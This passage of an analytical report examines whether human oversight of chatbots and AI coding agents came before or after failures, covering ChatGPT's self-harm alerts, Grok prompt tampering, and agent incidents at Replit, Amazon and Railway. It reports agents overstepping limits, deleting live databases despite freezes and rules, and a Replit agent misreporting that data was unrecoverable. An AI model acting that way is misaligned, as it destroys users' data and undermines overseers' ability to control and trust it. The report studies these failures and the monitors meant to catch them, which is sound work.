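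The parents allege, among other things, that OpenAI's software had detected the danger. According to passages of the complaint published by Tech Policy Press, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents argue that OpenAI had the technology to stop the conversations or send them to human reviewers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

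On the day of the suit, OpenAI described its existing safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Since early 2023, it had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and direct people to crisis lines. A small team also reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban those users or contact the police. OpenAI described no such review for users who might harm themselves, and said that, to protect their privacy, it did not report them to the police.

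OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, two and a half years after Microsoft restricted Bing's chats over a similar problem. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI encouraged users to take breaks during very long sessions but did not force them to stop.

If the family's figures are right, OpenAI could already detect the danger of self-harm automatically, and it employed people to review a different kind of danger. It lacked a procedure for sending the self-harm warnings to a person who could help.

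### What OpenAI had already planned

On the day of the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon". A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised them within a month and said they would notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. It also said it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year". OpenAI released the controls on September 29, less than five weeks after the suit.

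That speed makes it believable that some of the work had started before August. But OpenAI did not say when it decided to alert parents, which is the decision that matters most here. "Earlier this year" could mean any time from January to August, so the work may have begun before or after Adam's death in April. The public promise, the deadline and the release all came after the suit. The suit may have hurried a project that was already under way, and Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) linked the release to pressure from bereaved families.

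The alerts work in four steps, which the company set out in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025):

1. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other must accept it.
2. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews what the software has found.
4. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

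Parents cannot read the conversation. They receive only the information that OpenAI thinks they need to support their child.

Reviewers approve the message to the parent, but ChatGPT continues replying to the teenager without review. Their approval step protects families from some false alarms, though it takes time. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents needlessly, and preferred that to staying silent.

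The controls also depend on families knowing about them and teenagers agreeing to them. A teenager can unlink the account at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent. Adults had no equivalent until May 2026, when OpenAI let them nominate a friend or relative to receive similar alerts. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that a trained person would review every notification before it went out, and that it would try to do so in under an hour.

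OpenAI also changed the model. In October 2025 it reported that an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI set the standard and measured the result itself, but the update matters because it changes the replies themselves, including for people who never link an account.

### When the reviewers saw the account

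A mass shooting in Canada showed that human review can miss a danger even when software detects it. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company did not tell the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It would now report the same account. OpenAI also discovered the suspect's second account only after their name became public.

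According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun to refine the criteria several months before the letter, probably before the shooting. If it had rechecked the accounts it had already banned against the new criteria, it might have found this one in time, but O'Leary does not mention any such search. The original decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since many people write about violence without intending any, and a lower threshold would lead police to visit more of them. The case shows that the threshold reviewers apply can matter as much as having reviewers.

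OpenAI kept expanding its alerts to parents. In July 2026 it announced that it would tell parents when a teenager with a linked account broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added parental notifications about eating disorders.

### A disputed test of the alerts

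In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, in conversations of up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depended on an account's history rather than on how serious a message was.

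In another part of the testing, 450 prompts produced two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline. Two alerts for 450 prompts is less alarming than it sounds, because one alert can cover a whole conversation, and a message may warrant a helpline number but not an alert to a parent. The hour-long conversations that produced no alert are more worrying.

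OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours while OpenAI checks the parent's identity. It said it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but the linking process may still not have finished by then. A better test would link new accounts, wait a few days, and then repeat the conversations. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the software had missed the danger or a reviewer had decided against an alert, unless OpenAI published figures for both.

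Common Sense receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so it has little obvious reason to be unfairly harsh. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that in Common Sense's tests, ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but failed to refer the user to a crisis service in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have.

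A week after the report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a range of alleged illegal practices (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Grok's instructions, 2025

A chatbot can also go wrong because someone at the company changes it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, follows a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions the model receives with each conversation. Changing one sentence in the prompt can alter the chatbot's answers to everyone at once.

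On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X, including those who had asked about something else. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," the company said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat. It did not say who made the change or what happened to them, so its statement is the only evidence outsiders have that the change was unauthorized.

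xAI had given a similar explanation in February. Grok's instructions had then told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineering lead blamed a rogue employee. If both explanations are true, employees got round the company's controls twice in about three months, and xAI had not learned enough from the first case to prevent the second.

After the May incident, xAI announced additional checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and began publishing the prompts for anyone to examine. The review is a confirmation step before a change takes effect, while the monitoring team can only respond after users have seen the answers.

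Grok had further problems within two months. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's instructions in early July, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and that users complained of a shift to the right. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours.

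Sixteen hours is a long time for a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team. But the July incident doesn't show that anyone bypassed the new review, because xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised. Even when a review stops employees from acting alone, the company can still approve a bad change, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Entries for the three chatbots

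Bing's conversation cap, a technical limit, fits "added after a near miss" because the best-known conversations came from researchers and journalists who were probing the chatbot, and no serious harm is known to have followed. A reader who counts a hostile reply as harm would choose "added after harm".

For ChatGPT, the relevant check is that a person is told when a user may be in danger of self-harm. OpenAI introduced this check for teenagers after Adam Raine's death, so the entry is "added after harm", even if the company had begun work on it earlier. That entry depends on counting the death as an incident, which the family asserts and a court may yet reject. If the court rejects it, "added after a near miss" would be the better entry. The repair was of both kinds because OpenAI added human reviewers and changed the model.

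Grok belongs under "restored or strengthened after harm" because somebody bypassed an existing review and users received political claims they hadn't asked for. That harm is milder and harder to measure than a death or an injury. The fix relied mainly on people to approve changes and watch the results.

| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Added after a near miss | Technical limit |
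| ChatGPT (users in distress) | Added after harm | Both |
| Grok (changes to its instructions) | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision |

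## AI agents: approval before an action

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an AI agent can wait for a person's approval before each action. Five of the 20 systems are in this category. Replit's coding agent, Amazon's Kiro and the data-deletion interface of the hosting company Railway each lacked a check or had one that somebody could bypass, which led to lost data or an outage. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Operator have asked for approval since their release.

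### From a proposal to a running command

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request, for instance a command for the computer's terminal, and the program around the model decides whether to carry it out. The part that decides is the permission layer. Cursor (2026), a code editor with a built-in agent, documents its own version. In a mode called Auto-review, it handles each request in this order:

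1. If the request is on the user's list of trusted actions, it runs immediately.
2. If it is another terminal command that can work in a sandbox, it runs there. It can change the project's files, but it can't write elsewhere on the machine or, by default, use the network.
3. A second model, the classifier, examines everything else. It can allow the request or block it, in which case the agent may look for another way or ask the user for approval.

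Cursor also has a mode called Run Everything, which skips all of this and never asks.

If an agent's command isn't blocked, it runs with whatever credentials the agent has. These may be the developer's own login or a token, which is a string of characters that an online service accepts as proof of identity. The service usually can't distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

An approval prompt in an agent's own interface can be weak protection. Suppose an accounting service's website makes customers type their company's name before it deletes their records. The service also has an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it instructions and deletes the records as soon as it receives a valid token. An agent that uses the API bypasses the website's confirmation step. The agent's own program might still ask the developer for approval, but only if the developer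 has left the prompts on.

Even then, the prompt may not show what the action would do. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's account of its classifier, that a command to run a script can be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. A developer who sees only the script's name could approve a deletion without knowing it. A check at the accounting service would apply to every request, whichever program sent it.

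### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps, including for people who can't program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to make no more changes. On July 18 he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database, according to The Stack.

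The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. Replit was also using the same database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so a mistake during development could destroy live data. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but a backup existed and Replit restored the database. Lemkin pointed out that the app was a demonstration, though the data was real and he had lost about 100 hours of work.

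Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began separating development databases from live ones over the weekend. HackerNoon reported that the separation feature arrived that Monday. Masad also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss an app with users but not change anything.

The separation is a technical limit, because the agent can now damage the development copy without touching the live one. It also allows for a confirmation step. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, developers have to move changes into the live database themselves. Replit now flags changes that could remove data and lets the developer first test the app on an updated copy of the live database. This is much better than telling an agent to leave the data alone, because it doesn't rely on the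 agent following the instruction, but a developer who clicks through the warnings can still lose data.

### Kiro and the second approval

Amazon released Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*.

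A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval. But employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and the change went ahead without that approval.

Amazon disputes much of the story. It says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool or none. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so Amazon considers this a problem of "user access control", not AI autonomy.

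Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the environment too, but the agent still mattered, because Kiro proposed deleting everything, which an engineer might have hesitated to do. The main criticism is that there was no check by a second person. Kiro's default prompt doesn't address this, because the prompt goes to the engineer using Kiro, and a second person might have questioned a plan that the engineer had accepted. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

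Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with staff training. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon denied that this outage affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

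### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had gone down for nearly six hours that month. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note about a "trend of incidents", with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

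Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved such a tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

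The internal documents are somewhat hard to reconcile with the denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Managers probably at least considered a sign-off rule, but it is unclear whether it took effect, so Kiro's entry is based only on the peer review that Amazon confirmed after the December outage.

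### PocketOS: one request to Railway

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its data with Railway. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent found a token in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the volume's backups.

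On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway eventually recovered it from what the company says was a complete set of data.

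Both Cursor's instructions to the agent and PocketOS's own rules apparently prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the deletion shows that the written rules weren't enough. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Lemkin's code freeze had failed for the same reason.

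Crane does not say which approval settings PocketOS used in Cursor, or whether anyone saw an approval prompt. Cursor's permission layer may have failed, or it may have been set to allow such commands. Railway's API would have accepted the request in either case.

Railway already guarded against accidental deletion on its website, the dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume. But its API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API carrying out authenticated requests.

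The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete a database. He complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some tied to a single project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the loss. But Crane has a point, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Only tokens meant for outside apps have detailed permissions.

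### What Railway and Cursor changed

Within days of the agent's deletion of a customer's database, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, gives the incident as the reason, which makes this one of the clearest links between a failure and a repair among the 20 systems. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers choose tokens.

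Crane had asked for a stronger safeguard, a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a code sent to a phone, but Railway did not add one. An API request still marks the volume for deletion without anyone's approval, and a person can then cancel. Railway benefits because existing scripts keep working. The option to cancel would also have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it would be less useful to a customer who didn't notice a missing archive until the following week.

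Cursor's main change was Auto-review, the mode described above. *Auto-review Run Mode* introduced it as a way to work for longer with fewer approval prompts. It reached Cursor's command-line tool on June 22, 2026, and became the default for new users of the desktop program. Nothing shows that Cursor built it because of PocketOS. Gomes and McPeak don't mention the deletion and give approval fatigue as the reason: "After enough repeated prompts, people stop reading carefully".

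Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations in this mode. These figures show that Auto-review asks people less often, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on invented cases, some involving live data, so it might well have caught the PocketOS request. Cursor nevertheless warns in its documentation that Auto-review "is not a security boundary". Auto-review mostly replaces a person's approval with a model's, so it counts as a technical limit and adds no human oversight.

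### Claude Code and Operator

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Code a month later, both as previews for a limited group of users. They did different jobs and prompted users to approve different actions.

Claude Code, which works in a developer's terminal, could read the project's files freely but asked before editing a file or running a command that might change something. The developer could approve the action once or tell Claude Code to stop asking about that command. The program around the model enforced the approval requirement by type of action, so even a harmless command could trigger a prompt.

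Operator used a web browser to do errands such as ordering groceries. It could click and scroll without permission, but it was meant to ask before taking an action with real consequences, such as placing an order or sending an email. It handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and it required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email. This interrupted users less than asking before every click would have. But it relied largely on the model to recognise which actions were consequential, so Operator might not ask if the model misjudged one.

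Neither company is known to have added these steps because of an accident. Both seem to have been responding to foreseeable dangers. A coding agent can destroy work on the machine it runs on, and a browsing agent can spend its user's money. OpenAI also warned at launch that the model could make mistakes and that websites could contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user intended. In one of them, an agent attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic published examples from the log in 2026 to explain a newer feature that replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks, so they don't show why it designed the original prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature as the standard setting on most plans.

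Anthropic also made the model that deleted PocketOS's database, but the model was running inside Cursor. A confirmation step is part of the product built around a model, so another company that uses the same model has to add its own.

### Entries for the five agent systems

The Replit case fits "added after harm", although the harm was small and Replit reversed most of it. A reader who doesn't count the temporary loss of a demonstration database as harm would choose "added after a near miss". The repair was of both kinds, since Replit separated the databases and left developers to move changes between them.

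The relevant check in the Kiro case is approval by a second person, not the approval prompt Kiro had at release. Second-person approval was normal practice at AWS, but the engineer's permissions made it possible to skip. Amazon then made peer review mandatory, so the case counts as "restored or strengthened after harm".

The third system is Railway's deletion interface rather than the Cursor agent, because the interface carried out an irreversible deletion without a check. Although the dashboard already had a delay, the API had never had a check, so its new delay does not count as a restored one. The new delay is a technical limit, but like the cap on MCAS in the 737 MAX, it is meant to give a person enough time to step in.

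Claude Code and Operator both had confirmation steps when outsiders first used them. Their entries record only when those steps were introduced, because there was no failure and later fix to classify. Kiro also had its default approval prompt from the start, but it didn't prevent the outage.

| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Added after harm | Both |
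| Amazon's Kiro | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision |
| Railway's deletion interface | Added after harm | Technical limit |
| Claude Code | In place at release | None |
| OpenAI's Operator | In place at release | None |

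## How often oversight came after the failure, and why

Fourteen of the 20 systems gained or regained the relevant safeguard only after something had gone wrong. Eleven of the 14 had caused harm by then, while the other three had only revealed a danger. The remaining six had the safeguard at release.

The delay in the table runs from the failure or discovery to the main repair. A dash means there was nothing to repair.

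| System | Timing of the check | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both | Firing ban soon after; Weapon Safe by 2011 |
| Aegis | In place at release | Human decision | Years (new displays) |
| US nuclear weapons | Added after a near miss | Human decision | 18 months |
| Airbus A300 autopilot | Added after harm | Human decision | About 4 months from the crash, 9 years from the first near miss |
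| Boeing 737 MAX (MCAS) | In place at release | Both | 2 years |
| TCAS | In place at release | Technical limit | 16 months |
| Tesla Autopilot | Added after harm | Both | 5 years |
| GM Super Cruise | In place at release | None | – |
| Uber test cars | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both | 9 months |
| Facebook advertising categories | Added after a near miss | Human decision | Under 4 months |
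| Facebook's nudity filter | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both | 9 months |
| YouTube video removal | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision | 6 months |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Added after a near miss | Technical limit | Under 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT (users in distress) | Added after harm | Both | 5 months |
| Grok (changes to its instructions) | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision | Days (announcement) |
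| Replit's agent | Added after harm | Both | 3 days |
| Amazon's Kiro | Restored or strengthened after harm | Human decision | Not published |
| Railway's deletion interface | Added after harm | Technical limit | 1 week |
| Claude Code | In place at release | None | – |
| OpenAI's Operator | In place at release | None | – |

Seven repairs relied on human decisions alone, three on technical limits alone, and seven on both. Microsoft, xAI, Replit and Railway, which can change their products centrally, responded within three weeks. Tesla took five years. The longer time needed to change hardware doesn't fully explain that delay, because some of its models already had the cabin camera it eventually used.

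### How many new confirmation steps?

The 11 cases out of 20 (55%) involve different failings. In six, a check had already existed, but somebody had cut, bypassed or relaxed it. The other five systems had no adequate check until after the harm: the A300, Autopilot, ChatGPT, Replit's agent and Railway's interface. Railway added a technical limit rather than human oversight, so four of the 20 systems (20%) gained a new form of human oversight after harm.

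Of those four, only Replit gained a confirmation step on the system's own actions. Its developers now have to move changes into the live database themselves. The A300 got an easier override, and Autopilot got better monitoring of drivers' attention. OpenAI's reviewers approve alerts to parents but not ChatGPT's replies. The narrow share is therefore 5%, or 10% if OpenAI is generously included.

Confirmation steps are much more common among the restored checks. Patriot's Weapon Safe, Amazon's peer review and xAI's review of prompt changes all require a person's approval, as does human review before YouTube or Instagram removes a post. So among these systems, organisations more often weakened an existing confirmation step than failed to think of one.

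### Sorting the disputed cases the other way

Eight entries could reasonably go in a different category. Patriot and Autopilot could count as "in place at release", and the A300, ChatGPT and Replit as near misses. Facebook's advertising categories and Bing could move from near miss to harm. The nudity filter could move from "restored or strengthened" to "added", which wouldn't change the total after harm.

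| Timing | Main count | Fewest after harm | Most after harm | All eight changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place at release | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Added after a near miss | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Added after harm | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Restored or strengthened after harm | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total after harm** | **11** | **6** | **13** | **8** |

MCAS is a possible ninth. Pilots had switches that could stop it, but a strict reader might not count an override that an ordinary crew can't use in time. Moving MCAS to "added after harm" would raise the highest total to 14.

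Therefore, 12 to 15 of these 20 safeguards were late, and 6 to 14 came after harm. Most were late, but whether most came after harm depends on how one sorts the disputed cases.

### Why the share does not generalise

Failures leave more records than successes do, and an invented example shows how much this can distort a count.

Suppose there are 100 automated systems. Sixty have a human check, and three of those (5%) fail. The other 40 have no check, and 20 of those (50%) fail. A researcher who collects all 23 failures will find that 20, or 87%, lacked the check, even though most of the 100 systems had it.

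The 87% also doesn't show that the check works. If instead only 13 of the 100 systems had a check, and every system had the same 23% chance of failing, the researcher would again expect about 20 failures without a check and three with one.

| | With a check | Failures | Without a check | Failures | Share of failures without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check helps | 60 | 3 (5%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 87% |
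| The check does nothing | 13 | 3 (23%) | 87 | 20 (23%) | 87% |

To distinguish these two situations, the researcher would also have to count the systems that did not fail.

The 20 real systems have the same problem. Seventeen had a failure or a near miss, and only Super Cruise, Claude Code and Operator had neither. Adding ten more systems like those three would lower the share with late safeguards from 70% to 47%.

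The count probably also includes too few near misses. A company that notices a danger and adds a check may never tell anyone, and outsiders may later assume the check was always there.

### What larger counts exist

No published study appears to have measured, in a representative set of automated systems, how often human oversight was added only after a failure. Researchers have counted related things, mostly using public collections of news reports about AI failures.

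In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the responses reported in 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents into 32 types. Investigations appeared in 30 to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the collection, and restrictions on the system or its use in 20 to 25%. None of the 32 types is the addition of a human approval step, so the study doesn't show how often one was added after a failure. Adding that type might not help much, because each entry rests on a single news article, often the first about the incident, which a journalist may have written before the company fixed anything.

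In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of cases and described these actions as "largely reactive". This is almost certain to be true, because companies rarely withdraw a product before something goes wrong. Outsiders such as journalists and users detected 95% of the incidents, but the study acknowledges that a database built from news reports will miss most of the problems that companies catch themselves.

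The study also found that 87.5% of the incidents companies had detected internally showed evidence of the monitoring required by the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. This comparison is close to circular, because the researchers counted how a company detected an incident as part of the evidence of monitoring.

Official explanations are even rarer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the same database's editors, who began tagging responses in 2023, had tagged one for only 48 of 962 incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and says that comparing many incidents requires a common way to classify and report them.

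Older industries have no better figure for how often oversight came after a failure, despite their longer history. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) collects cases in which accidents led to new rules. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain took responsibility for offshore safety away from its Department of Energy to avoid a conflict between safety and production. International language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers followed an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people, and countries had until 2011 to comply.

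Shipping has a similar record. In *Maritime human factors and IMO policy*, Schröder-Hinrichs, Hollnagel and colleagues (2013) report that international rules on human factors at sea have often been responses to accidents. The usual response combined mainly technical rules with new procedures and training, much like the "both" entries among the 20 systems. But "often" doesn't specify what share of the rules followed accidents, and a history of accidents that led to rules leaves out rules made before an accident.

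In *The FAA*, Lutte and Bowen come closer to a test by examining the FAA's reputation as a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people die. They compared the agency's inspections, new rules and penalties in the 12 months before and after six airline disasters between 1988 and 1999, each with at least 100 deaths. Activity rose by 5% to 268% after the four disasters in the United States and fell by 10% to 12% after the two abroad. This supports the nickname, but six disasters are a small sample, and more inspections after a crash don't show what share of safety rules were introduced only after one.

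### Cost, speed and reliance on a person

Cost and speed best explain cases where organisations cut back existing checks. Uber halved the crew of its test cars, and Facebook and YouTube ran short of reviewers during the pandemic. Speed explains why the Army used automatic firing against missiles, and partly explains why Railway's interface deleted data at once. Cost is a weaker explanation for Grok, where somebody bypassed a review that xAI had already paid for.

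US agencies generally have to show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, a practice that The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces to executive orders of 1978. Before an accident, the costs of a safety rule are concrete and its benefits uncertain. The site argues that this biases rulemaking against early action.

In cars and aircraft, companies relied on a person who was already at the controls. Airbus and Boeing expected pilots to overrule the automation, and Tesla and Uber expected someone to be watching the road. A company that makes this assumption may not notice that a check is missing, because it already counts that person as the check.

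The same assumption once shaped road safety in general. Lupo describes an older American approach that tried to prevent collisions through better engineering, driver education and traffic rules. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on US roads, and policy began to shift towards seat belts and other equipment that protects people in a collision.

### Old judgements and unimagined harms

Some makers and regulators kept relying on a judgement about risk after circumstances had changed. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode came from an earlier system designed for skies with far fewer aircraft, and Boeing used a decades-old assumption about how quickly pilots react. NHTSA didn't revisit its 2017 finding on Autopilot for more than four years, despite further deaths. Railway built its interface for scripts that developers had written in advance, and didn't change it when AI agents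 began making up their own requests.

The claim that nobody had imagined the harm is much harder to defend, because in the six cases of a restored check, somebody had already seen a reason to have one. Before the failures, Airbus knew of three near misses, Railway delayed deletions on its website, Tesla checked for drivers' hands on the wheel, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines.

That leaves only Replit's agent among the 11 systems that got their safeguard after harm had occurred. Even in that case, Claude Code had been prompting developers for approval for about five months when Replit's agent deleted the database.

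Facebook's antisemitic advertising categories and perhaps Bing's strange replies in long chats come closest to being unimagined harms, though neither fully fits. Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was, because people can know that a harm is possible without knowing whether it is likely enough to justify paying for a safeguard.

### What a disaster changes

Knowledge of a danger may achieve little until people with authority pay attention to it. Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws such attention a "focusing event". Birkland (2009) writes in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that disaster policy often changes in response to events, because attacks and disasters create political pressure to "do something". His earlier book *After Disaster* found that media coverage and the extent of the damage were associated with greater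 attention to the problem, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

Collision avoidance fits this theory well. The near collision over Japan in 2001 did not lead to a change in the international rule on TCAS, but the deaths at Überlingen did. Similarly, Airbus's modification became compulsory only after the Nagoya crash.

The nuclear locks are a counterexample, since a tour of some air bases was enough to persuade Congress's atomic energy committee. The theory also applies less well to companies that act without a regulator's order, as most of the online platforms and AI companies among the 20 did. Press coverage, lawsuits and angry customers may have put similar pressure on them.

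Researchers disagree about whether having an identifiable company to blame helps. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reports of self-driving incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations. It attributes quick reactions, such as Uber's suspension of testing within nine days of the Tempe crash, to regulatory and reputational pressure on identifiable companies.

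Richards and colleagues found, however, that accountability was no more likely when an identifiable company was involved. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown people prompted the greatest demand for new laws. Both findings may be right, because a fatal crash brings far more pressure than most incidents in a database. The 20 systems can't show whether having an identifiable maker affects accountability, since all of them have one.

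Pressure to act quickly can also produce a bad fix. Birkland argues that the emergency response to the September 11 attacks worked reasonably well, yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new department focused on terrorism. Attention to natural disasters declined, and Hurricane Katrina followed in 2005. Patriot is a smaller example among the 20 systems. The standby arrangement that commanders improvised after the loss of the Tornado contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later.

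Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note in *Recalibrating risk* that much has been written about crises that lead to regulation. The summary of *Policy Shock*, the book that contains their chapter, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that disguise inaction to tighter standards. A new rule after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that anyone has fixed the underlying problem.

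### Collingridge's dilemma

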